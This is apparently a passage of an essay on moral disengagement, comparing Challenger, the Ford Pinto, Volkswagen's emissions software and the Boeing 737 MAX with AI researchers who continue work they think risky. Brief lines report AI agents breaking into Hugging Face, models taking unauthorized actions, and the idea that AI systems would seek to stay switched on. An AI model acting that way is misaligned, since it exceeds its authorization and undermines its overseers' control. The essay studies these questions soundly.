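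Witnesses told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident what happened next. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he added that he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, argued that the data didn't support a new temperature limit. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Arnold Thompson and Roger Boisjoly, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs from earlier flights. Then a senior vice president, Jerald Mason, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. Stanley Reinartz of Marshall then asked everyone on the line whether they disagreed, and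 nobody spoke.

Boisjoly was not morally disengaged, but he left the decision to managers. He argued until he thought nobody was listening, and he left the room "feeling badly defeated". He also testified that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it, so he saw no point in doing more.

The engineers' silence on the call mattered a great deal. Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, the next morning that Thiokol and Marshall agreed. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. That is easy to say afterwards, but Hardy's statement during the call that he wouldn't overrule Thiokol gives it some support. Diffusion of responsibility probably doesn't explain the engineers' silence, because they had just lost the argument to their own bosses and had no reason to think that somebody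 else would object.

Lund is a better candidate for moral disengagement. Earlier that evening, he had concluded by his own standards that the launch should not go ahead. He told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that this time he felt he had to prove the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He realized only days later that the burden of proof had switched.

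Whether Lund was disengaged depends on why he accepted the switch. It may have relieved him of a painful conflict with a customer, or the managers may have persuaded him. The managers had discussed tests in which O-rings still sealed after technicians cut large pieces out of them. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer, but people can give in to a customer whether or not their conscience troubles them.

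### Why the damage had come to seem normal

The Commission believed that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan challenged it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke safety rules to stay on schedule, but found that they had largely followed the rules.

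Vaughan called the problem the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known departure from a safety standard because nothing has gone wrong yet. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode at all. When some did and the shuttle came back safely, engineers analyzed the damage and decided there was a margin of safety, and flights continued. They judged later damage against the damage they had already accepted.

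Much of the testimony fits this account. After serious erosion in 1985, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. His project had stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion didn't appear in the reports that would have alerted more senior officials. On the night before the launch, he objected to a new temperature rule partly because the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times without one. Even Boisjoly had what he called a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in ordinary weather.

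If Vaughan is right, most of these people did not feel they were doing anything wrong, so they had no need for moral disengagement. They thought they were managing a known risk competently. Asking them to search their consciences would have achieved little. They needed someone to ask why they now accepted erosion in a seal that was never supposed to erode.

Normalization explains the years before the accident better than it explains the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers objected because they did not regard a launch in such cold as normal. They had trouble proving their point, partly because hot gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly admitted he couldn't quantify his concern. A better comparison would have included the flights with no O-ring damage. All four launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. The engineers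 were right to worry, but their analysis was incomplete, which is not a moral failing.

In 2003, a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged another shuttle, Columbia. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and the investigators drew an explicit parallel with Challenger. Most of the managers had changed by then, which is some evidence that the process doesn't depend on the character of particular managers.

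### The Ford Pinto

In 1970 Ford introduced the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could puncture it. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld damages for a boy who had been severely burned in a Pinto fire. The court cited evidence that the tank had failed in Ford's own crash tests at about 21 miles per hour, and that senior managers had gone ahead with production even though the fixes were cheap.

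Dennis Gioia became Ford's recall coordinator in 1973. By his own description, he had been "a prototypical 'Child of the 1960s'", with long hair, high principles and a low opinion of how business treated society. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, Gioia (1992) tries to explain why someone with those views never recommended recalling the Pinto.

Gioia compares the job to a fireman's, with problems large and small constantly coming through his office. He handled them with what psychologists call a script, a mental routine for understanding and responding to a familiar kind of situation. Following this script, he looked for a part that failed often and for a cause he could trace. The first reports of Pinto fires showed neither, and the script included no moral considerations.

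A burned-out Pinto at a company depot disturbed Gioia enough that he brought up the model with his department. He then voted with everyone else against a recall. The department later learned of crash test data suggesting that the Pinto might have a fault that justified a recall, but again decided against one. Ford recalled the Pinto in 1978, after Gioia had left.

For most of this time, Gioia wasn't morally disengaging, because he saw no moral question that he needed to explain away. He argues that theories of ethical decision-making wrongly assume people recognize a dilemma when they face one. His account is close to Kelman's idea of routinization, in which standard procedures leave people few occasions to ask what their work is for. His response to the burned car is harder to classify, because the car made him see the victims, and the lack of a traceable cause may then have served as an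 excuse.

Gioia wrote his account about 17 years after leaving Ford, when he was a professor of management. It may flatter him, because believing that one failed to notice something is more comfortable than believing that one noticed and looked away. But he could have used the easier defense that his actions were legal and probably ethical by the standards of the time. He thinks they were, and he still asks whether they were moral.

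His account also covers only the recall office. The people who saw the crash tests before production began had much less excuse for missing the danger, and his script can't explain their decision.

### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and accepted a statement of facts about its diesel cars. According to the statement, its engineers realized in 2006 that they couldn't design an engine that would meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides and still appeal to customers, so they wrote software that detected when a car was in a laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only then.

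In November 2006, some engineers took their objections to a supervisor, who told them to go ahead and not get caught. In 2012, engineers again explained the software to supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution had caused about 60 early deaths in the United States.

The engineers who objected had recognized the problem, and their objection went to someone with the authority to stop it. An instruction not to get caught is also hard to reconcile with an honest belief that the software was proper. Of the four cases, this one looks most like obedience, because people protested to an authority, received an order and complied. But they could also have complied out of fear of losing their jobs, loyalty to colleagues or a wish to see the diesel engine succeed, and the statement of facts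 contains little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, misled American regulators about the cars in 2015. In a letter to the judge who later sentenced him to seven years in prison, he wrote that he felt misused by his own company and had followed a script approved by his superiors. The letter is an almost pure example of displacement of responsibility. But Schmidt wrote it when he was hoping for a shorter sentence, so it is poor evidence of what he told himself when he met the regulators.

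### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals.

A 2020 investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that different people at Boeing had known different parts of the danger. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked whether the plane was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing then made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but the technical pilots who dealt with the regulator about pilot training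 didn't know this at first.

Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, found out about the change in November 2016. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them about the change. That was a fair defense of what Forkner had already said, but it didn't settle what they should do now that they knew. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that the two later concealed the change from the regulator. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

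The division of labor can explain how Boeing changed MCAS without the technical pilots noticing, but not why the information still didn't reach the people writing the regulator's report after the pilots had noticed.

Other messages show that staff were uneasy. One employee said he wouldn't put his family on a plane whose pilots had trained on the MAX simulators. Another wrote in 2018 that God still hadn't forgiven him for what he had covered up the year before. The messages show people carrying on with work that troubled them, but because they mostly concerned the simulators rather than MCAS, they aren't evidence that the writers foresaw the crashes. Successful moral disengagement should have left the writers calmer, so they are more like the Ruth who lay awake over the carbon monoxide report and kept tuning the valve.

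In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, emailed the head of the 737 program and recommended halting production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Production continued. Nobody has established that the factory's mistakes caused either 737 MAX crash. Like Boisjoly, Pierson told the right person, but that person could simply say no.

### Looking for excuses in company files

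A reader could label each sentence in a company's files, such as the Boeing messages, with a mechanism of moral disengagement. White, Bandura and Bero did this systematically in *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* and found nearly every mechanism in the tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and silica industries. They counted attacks on critics, such as scientists who published unwelcome findings, as well as attacks on victims, though a company may attack critics just to protect its sales.

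Historians had collected the documents on lead, vinyl chloride and silica for their own research into these industries. The files therefore came from companies whose products or dust had injured people, and the study's researchers knew this when they read them. The study's summary contains no mention of a comparison group of harmless companies. A vaccine manufacturer's files would presumably also contain statements of worthy purposes and comparisons with something worse.

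Knowing the outcome changes how people interpret remarks made before it. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Because we know seven people died, his complaint looks like a manager dismissing a danger. If the O-rings had held, the same complaint, made in the same state of mind, might have looked like a manager insisting that people follow an agreed procedure.

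Researchers could reduce this problem by having people code files on both safe and dangerous products without knowing which products had turned out to be dangerous. If the mechanisms of moral disengagement were equally common in both sets, counting them would do little to explain why companies cause harm. Even a good count would miss people like Gioia, who left no excuses in the files because he didn't think he needed any.

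### What happens to engineering students

Gioia brought strong principles to Ford but stopped applying them there. The sociologist Erin Cech has studied whether engineers start to lose interest in the public's welfare while they are still students.

In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) followed 245 students who entered engineering programs in 2003 at MIT, Smith College, Olin College and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. She asked them to rate how important three things were to a successful career, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how important four social goals were to them personally, on a scale the paper gives as 1 to 4 in one place and 1 to 5 in another.

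| | First year | Third or fourth year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance to a successful career** | | | |
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| **Personal importance** | | | |
| Improving society | 3.32 | 3.24 | −0.08 |
| Being active in the community | 2.87 | 2.68 | −0.19 |
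| Promoting racial understanding | 2.59 | 2.20 | −0.39 |
| Helping others in need | 3.11 | 2.89 | −0.22 |

Every average fell, but by very different amounts. Students still thought professional and ethical responsibilities were important, and cared nearly as much about improving society as they had at the start. The largest drop was in the importance of understanding how people use machines. That question is about what makes a career successful, so some students may have lowered their answers because they learned what employers reward, without caring less themselves.

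*Disengaging or disappearing* raises the possibility that some socially motivated students leave engineering. This would affect who becomes an engineer, but it can't easily explain Cech's results, because she included only students who stayed and compared their later answers with their earlier ones.

Cech attributes the decline partly to the programs. Students who thought in their first year that their program emphasized ethics, policy and a broad education tended to keep more of their concern. She calls this relationship causal, but her regressions can't establish that, because students who care about ethics may be quicker to notice it in their courses. Her model of the change in students' personal goals also accounted for only about 6% of the variation, even with gender and university included. The study had no comparison group from another field, such as history, so we can't tell how much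 of the decline comes from studying engineering rather than from growing older between 18 and 21.

Her larger study, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), followed 326 students, more than half of them at MIT, from their first year until 18 months after graduation. Among those who took engineering jobs, concern for public welfare did not recover after college. Cech thinks three beliefs keep it low: that social concerns are irrelevant to "real" engineering, that social skills are worth less than technical ones, and that people succeed or fail on their merits.

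This disengagement differs somewhat from Bandura's. In his theory, people keep their moral standards and find ways around them, whereas Cech's students reported that some of their standards mattered less to them. If their standards did weaken, an engineer who builds something harmful without feeling guilty may no longer hold any standard that it violates. An engineer who believes that social concerns lie outside engineering could also keep her standards but, as with Gioia's script, see no occasion to apply them.

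### Does ethics training change what engineers do?

Cech and Finelli's *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (2022) cites an interview study in which 72.5% of engineers had witnessed or been involved in an ethical dilemma during their careers. It also cites a survey in which 7% said such a dilemma was the main reason they had left a previous job.

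In their own study, they and two colleagues asked 120 employed American engineers to imagine an incident on a team designing a phone camera. In one version, a supervisor had falsified data on whether the camera's materials were toxic. Engineers who remembered undergraduate training in their responsibilities to the public were less likely to call the problem irrelevant to their work or to say that such things happen all the time. They were also less likely to feel uncomfortable about reporting it. The training may not have caused these differences, because the researchers randomly assigned only the stories, and reporting an imagined incident carries no risk.

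Cech and Finelli's later study, *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), comes closer to measuring real conduct. In a representative sample of practicing American engineers, those who had received this training in engineering classes were more likely to have noticed ethical issues at work and to have acted on something that concerned them. Training from employers or professional societies made comparatively little difference. Nearly a third of the engineers had never had such training, and Cech told Michigan Engineering's *Educating people first engineers* (2024) that only about a third had received it in their undergraduate programs.

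These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Conscientious students may choose more ethics classes, and conscientious engineers may be more likely to remember them. An engineer who notices more problems also has more opportunities to act, so the training may help people notice problems without making them more willing to act on them. To separate these effects, researchers would have to assign students to classes at random and find out years later how they had handled problems at work.

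The four cases suggest where training might help. It might have led Gioia to ask a question his script left out. Boisjoly had already asked the question and argued about the answer, and Volkswagen's engineers had objected before they complied. These engineers needed someone in authority to listen, or a way to refuse that didn't depend on their bosses. According to research that Cech and Finelli review, most engineers don't know what legal protection whistleblowers have, and many think resisting is usually too risky.

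Cech's group also interviewed 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering about AI. Most were deeply concerned about its ethical and public welfare problems, but the majority felt unprepared to deal with them at work. They said their courses often left AI ethics out or treated it as a soft skill.

### A harm that hasn't happened

In all four cases, someone in the organization knew something important about the danger before the public did. Several people raised it with a superior who could overrule them, and the work went on. Few of them seem to have been as untroubled as moral disengagement theory would suggest.

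The dangers were also fairly definite. Engineers could chill an O-ring, crash a car, measure exhaust or simulate a failed sensor. Nobody can safely run an equivalent test for an AI catastrophe, so well-informed people can disagree about that danger for much longer.

Several of the explanations depend on somebody not knowing about the danger. The officials in charge of the Challenger launch testified that they had never heard about Thiokol's objections, and the Commission thought better communication would probably have prevented the launch. But AI executives already know about the risk of catastrophe. A risk-aware researcher has by definition noticed the overall risk, so she can't be in Gioia's position about it either. She may still not know about particular hazards, because a company can hide a failed safety test from her.

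Normalization of deviance could carry over to AI companies more directly. Each time a company releases a more capable model and no disaster follows, its staff may become more comfortable with the next release. Some of this confidence is reasonable, since a safe release is evidence about the model that was released. But Boisjoly objected that flights in mild weather were weak evidence about a launch in the cold, and past models may likewise be weak evidence about a far more capable one. A falling standard is also easier to spot if someone wrote it down in advance. NASA at least had a design in which the O-rings weren't supposed to erode, while an AI company that never specifies what would make it stop has nothing comparable to check itself against.

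Lund's question about the burden of proof also applies to AI. If researchers must prove that a model is dangerous before the company will delay its release, they may be unable to do so even when nobody can show that the model is safe.

These cases are famous because they ended badly. There must be many others in which engineers objected, managers overruled them and nothing happened, but nobody has counted them. We therefore can't use these four cases to estimate how often such warnings are right, though they can help explain how people come to carry on despite a warning.

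## What AI researchers say about the risk and their part in it

Investigators had to use testimony and old messages to work out what the engineers at Thiokol and Boeing were thinking. Many AI researchers have said publicly what they think while the work is still going on, and thousands of others have answered surveys. How worried they seem depends a great deal on what they are asked.

### What the surveys found

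In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed nearly 100,000 people who had recently posted AI papers online. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analyzed 4,260 of the replies in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). The respondents worked in at least 92 countries, and 77% of them were at universities or research organizations.

Researchers answered the survey question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. About 3% of researchers named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for lost jobs. Another 4% named control or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Existential risk, control or alignment, and all related categories, such as "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment", together make up at most 12%.

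This doesn't show how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

AI Impacts, a research group, instead asks researchers who publish at the main machine learning conferences for probabilities. Its *FAQ* describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. The median chance they gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. So a large minority, perhaps half, would count as risk-aware by the one-in-ten threshold, even though hardly anyone in the UCL survey named extinction as their main worry.

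Each team has criticized the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they could forecast the future. AI Impacts replies that its numbers are rough guesses but still refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. It adds that 15% of the people it contacted responded, and puts UCL's response rate at 4%. UCL reports 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in its analysis are 4.3% of those invited.

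A low response rate matters most if worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

That is good evidence that activists didn't inflate the result, but it also makes the number harder to interpret. Many of these respondents may never have considered the question before the survey. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A researcher who gives an estimate without much thought has hardly formed a belief that could trouble their conscience. The puzzle about risk-aware researchers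 applies more strongly to those who have thought about the danger and still hold the belief.

### Who they think is responsible

Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because developers of other technologies have found it easy to leave responsibility to users.

But nearly a quarter of the written worries were about what users might do with AI. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. The survey's full report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), adds that researchers wanted the public involved downstream rather than upstream, and that researchers and the public disagreed about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

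People can also easily agree that "the people who create AI systems" are responsible while thinking of someone else. A mathematician who publishes a faster training method may not feel that she has created a system. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This finding is very informative about what companies owe the public, but it also leaves open what one engineer in a company of thousands owes.

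About half of the UCL respondents (51%) thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The survey didn't define the term, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

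These may be different people within the same group, but one person could also hold both views. A researcher who thinks AGI will arrive whatever anyone does can be frightened of it and still see no point in holding back. This is the replacement argument applied to a whole field.

### Why the leading companies may differ

Most of the people in these surveys don't build the most powerful models. The UCL sample included theorists and scientists who apply AI to other subjects. When surveys separate industry from academia, "industry" covers any company that employs AI researchers.

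Working in industry in this broad sense doesn't seem to make people more worried. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the 3% figure was about the same for both groups. Researchers at companies were more likely to think the public worries too much.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found something similar. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Industry researchers averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The groups were small, with about 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship program.

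Field also found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but the overlap suggests that agreeing that researchers should be "concerned" doesn't commit a researcher to much.

The leading companies may differ partly because people who expect AI to become extremely powerful have more reason to want to work there. Their staff also see models that the public hasn't seen and meet colleagues who talk about the danger. Most of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Those who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. Learning about the arguments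 may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

The big surveys are also old for such a fast-moving subject. UCL finished collecting answers two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Researchers can favor a slowdown without expecting extinction, so this result alone doesn't show how far opinion has moved since 2024.

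### *Pacing the Frontier*

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures.

The statement is about AI systems that do the research to build better AI systems. The leading companies believe they may be close to building such systems, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace "the frontier of automated AI development."

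Fortune (2026) described the statement as a request for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, and it commits the signers to nothing in their own work, so a person could sign it with a clear conscience and go on to train a larger model.

It says competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, since each is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." His wording makes stopping a choice for the people who run a company, whereas "pressure" sounds like something that happens to the company.

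Some of the signers do run these companies. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as well as its chief science officer and OpenAI's chief research officer. A junior engineer can't do much about the competitive pressure. Amodei can decide how his company responds to it, and his company also adds to the pressure on everyone else.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. A long public list of names can create it, and so end any pluralistic ignorance among engineers who privately want a slowdown. Schulman added that he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved, and if he is right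 that they can, they don't have to wait for the government.

### A resignation from Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, most of it at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote.

He thought OpenAI and Anthropic had different problems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". They believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

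Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. He urged other researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like, and asked whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. He was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

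His resignation cost him money. Anthropic's employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months, and he left two months before that, as he told Axios in an interview that Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He still had shares in OpenAI, but a warning that the whole industry is dangerous was unlikely to raise their price. This is fairly strong evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

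In the same interview, he said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This is consistent with his charge that the company isn't acting responsibly if he objects to the race itself, rather than to Anthropic breaking a rule. He feared what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The managers in Vaughan's account of Challenger also followed their rules, but those rules had come to allow unsafe decisions.

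He also told Mills that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this can help justify pushing ahead. He hedged the remark heavily, and after four months he knew the company less well than many others did. But the remark concerns the belief that the case for racing depends on, and he had heard that belief expressed at work.

### The replies

Two people who lead safety research at Anthropic agreed the same night with much of what the departing critic said about the company, though both were giving their own views. Companies don't usually confirm such criticism.

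Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10% within a decade, wrote that Coxon was right about what people at the company believe. VandeHei and Allen quote the rest of his reply, in which he said the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

Samuel Marks works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make an extinction-level outcome less likely. He wrote that developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers, who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He also wrote that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

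Marks's explanation is an informed observer's account of his colleagues, and it combines two different motives. The fear of worse rivals could justify the work if it is well founded. Commercial incentives can explain the work but can't justify exposing the public to a risk of death. Marks doesn't say how much each motive contributes, and it would be hard to tell from a company's behavior, because either motive would lead it to build quickly.

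Amodei responded with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on September 12. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) compares the essay with Coxon's posts. Both emphasize the danger of AI systems that improve themselves, and Amodei includes the work "at Anthropic" in this. Coxon wrote that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

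Paddo concludes that they never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control. This may overlook another possible disagreement, about what happens if one careful company stops. In a passage that Lockwood quotes from the January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had argued that the commercial race would make it harder for companies to concentrate on the risks of autonomous AI, and that legislation was the only solution. Someone who believes this can honestly support a slowdown for everyone and oppose one for his own company alone.

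Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks AI companies exaggerate how much the problem is purely one of coordination. "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot,'" he told Reuters, whose report ran in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He thinks people doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

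Companies have slowed down somewhat on their own. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorized actions. OpenAI also told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. So competition doesn't rule out every pause, though a short pause after an embarrassing accident sets a company back much less than a long one.

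### Who is speaking

Hubinger and Marks do safety research, so they can say that their work is meant to reduce the danger. This doesn't explain how someone who shares their fears could work on making models more capable, though Marks gives an explanation on behalf of people who do.

Coxon worked on capabilities before he left, but people also leave safety jobs. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 without specifying why. His letter mentioned "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but stayed in the industry and now works at Anthropic.

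Capabilities researchers who think their work could be catastrophic but stay have said the least as individuals. Some of the best known are the research leaders who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, added a comment that AI is progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for" and will bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". He didn't say why he still contributes to that progress.

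Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that more powerful AI will be needed to make later AI safe. He also called a race towards self-improving AI risky and said he favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

Such people may stay quiet because they own shares whose value depends on their employer's reputation, or because they fear for their jobs. In video testimonials that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that the companies celebrate those who build new models more than those who urge caution. This can discourage engineers from criticizing new models even if no one forbids it.

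### The statements and the eight mechanisms

Readers can use Bandura's list to examine what these people say, but it can't establish that anyone is morally disengaged, because a justification can be sincere and even true.

*Moral justification* is easy to find. Coxon says Anthropic's staff believe they must build the technology because nobody else will do so responsibly. Pachocki argues that safety requires more powerful AI, which also gives capabilities work a worthy purpose. Coxon's remark about excessive paranoia is the closest these statements come to evidence that people hold such beliefs because they bring relief. But one former employee's impression of his colleagues is weak evidence, and a company with dangerous rivals would also talk about them a lot.

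*Advantageous comparison* appears in the claim that other developers are worse. Governments make this claim too. A US Treasury official said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Other comparisons don't make the work look better, and presumably aren't meant to comfort the people who make them. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, and Gao wrote of "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

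Bandura's *attribution of blame* includes both blaming the victims and believing that circumstances forced one to act. Nobody quoted here blames the people who would die, but the statement's sentence about competitive pressure fits the second form well. Irving objects to exactly this claim. Marks cites commercial incentives alongside the race, which is less convenient for developers and sounds less like an excuse, since people making excuses don't usually volunteer that money is part of the reason.

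Individual researchers rarely use *euphemistic labeling*. They write plainly, as in "AI could kill all humans". The official language is softer. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that "capability development rapidly accelerates", which makes the acceleration sound independent of the signers. "Pacing" is also a gentle word for slowing down or, if Irving is right, for not speeding up very much. But more than a thousand people at rival companies had to agree on the text, so bland wording is to be expected. Coxon's claim that executives choose their words to sound sensible is better evidence of euphemism, if it is accurate.

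These statements fit the mechanism of *disregard or distortion of consequences* least well. Tobacco companies denied for years that cigarettes were deadly. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high". Coxon's lost shares and Hubinger's admission that there is no plan are hard to explain as advertising, although some critics suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. That would also distort the consequences, but in the opposite direction.

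Someone can state a risk openly and still avoid thinking about it. It is easy to repeat a number such as 10% without picturing what it would mean for one's own children. Coxon seems to have had this in mind when he asked researchers to consider what the coming years would feel like and said that OpenAI's staff hadn't internalized the stakes. Researchers' public statements can show that they don't deny the risk, but not what they think about day to day.

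*Dehumanization* is absent too, and it is hard to see how it could work here, because the people who would die in an AI catastrophe include the researchers and everyone they know. Coxon wrote that the companies were gambling with "our" lives. A researcher may still feel little about eight billion deaths because they are too abstract to imagine, but that is different from feeling contempt for the victims.

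*Displacement of responsibility* doesn't clearly appear, since none of these researchers says that a manager ordered the work. They do ask the government to coordinate a slowdown, but that isn't displacement, because a rule that binds every company may be something no company can impose. It would become displacement if they took the government's inaction as permission and thought that the government would therefore be responsible for what they built in the meantime. The statement neither implies nor excludes this.

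*Diffusion of responsibility* is the hardest to judge, because it concerns how responsible people feel. Many of the statements are about "AI developers" or "the world", which could reflect a feeling that everyone shares the responsibility, or could be accurate, since no single person is building this technology. Irving said it was "on me and the rest of the field to be direct", accepting a duty but also sharing it with others. The people who speak publicly are also likely to be those who feel most responsible, because an engineer who feels that the danger is everyone's problem, and so not particularly hers, has little reason to post anything.

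## Why risk-aware researchers continue: the explanations compared

David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, commented when he signed *Pacing the Frontier* that he felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't lead to a negotiated slowdown soon. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes another signer from OpenAI, Geoff Penington, who used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find but wrote, "Right now I kind of wish it was harder."

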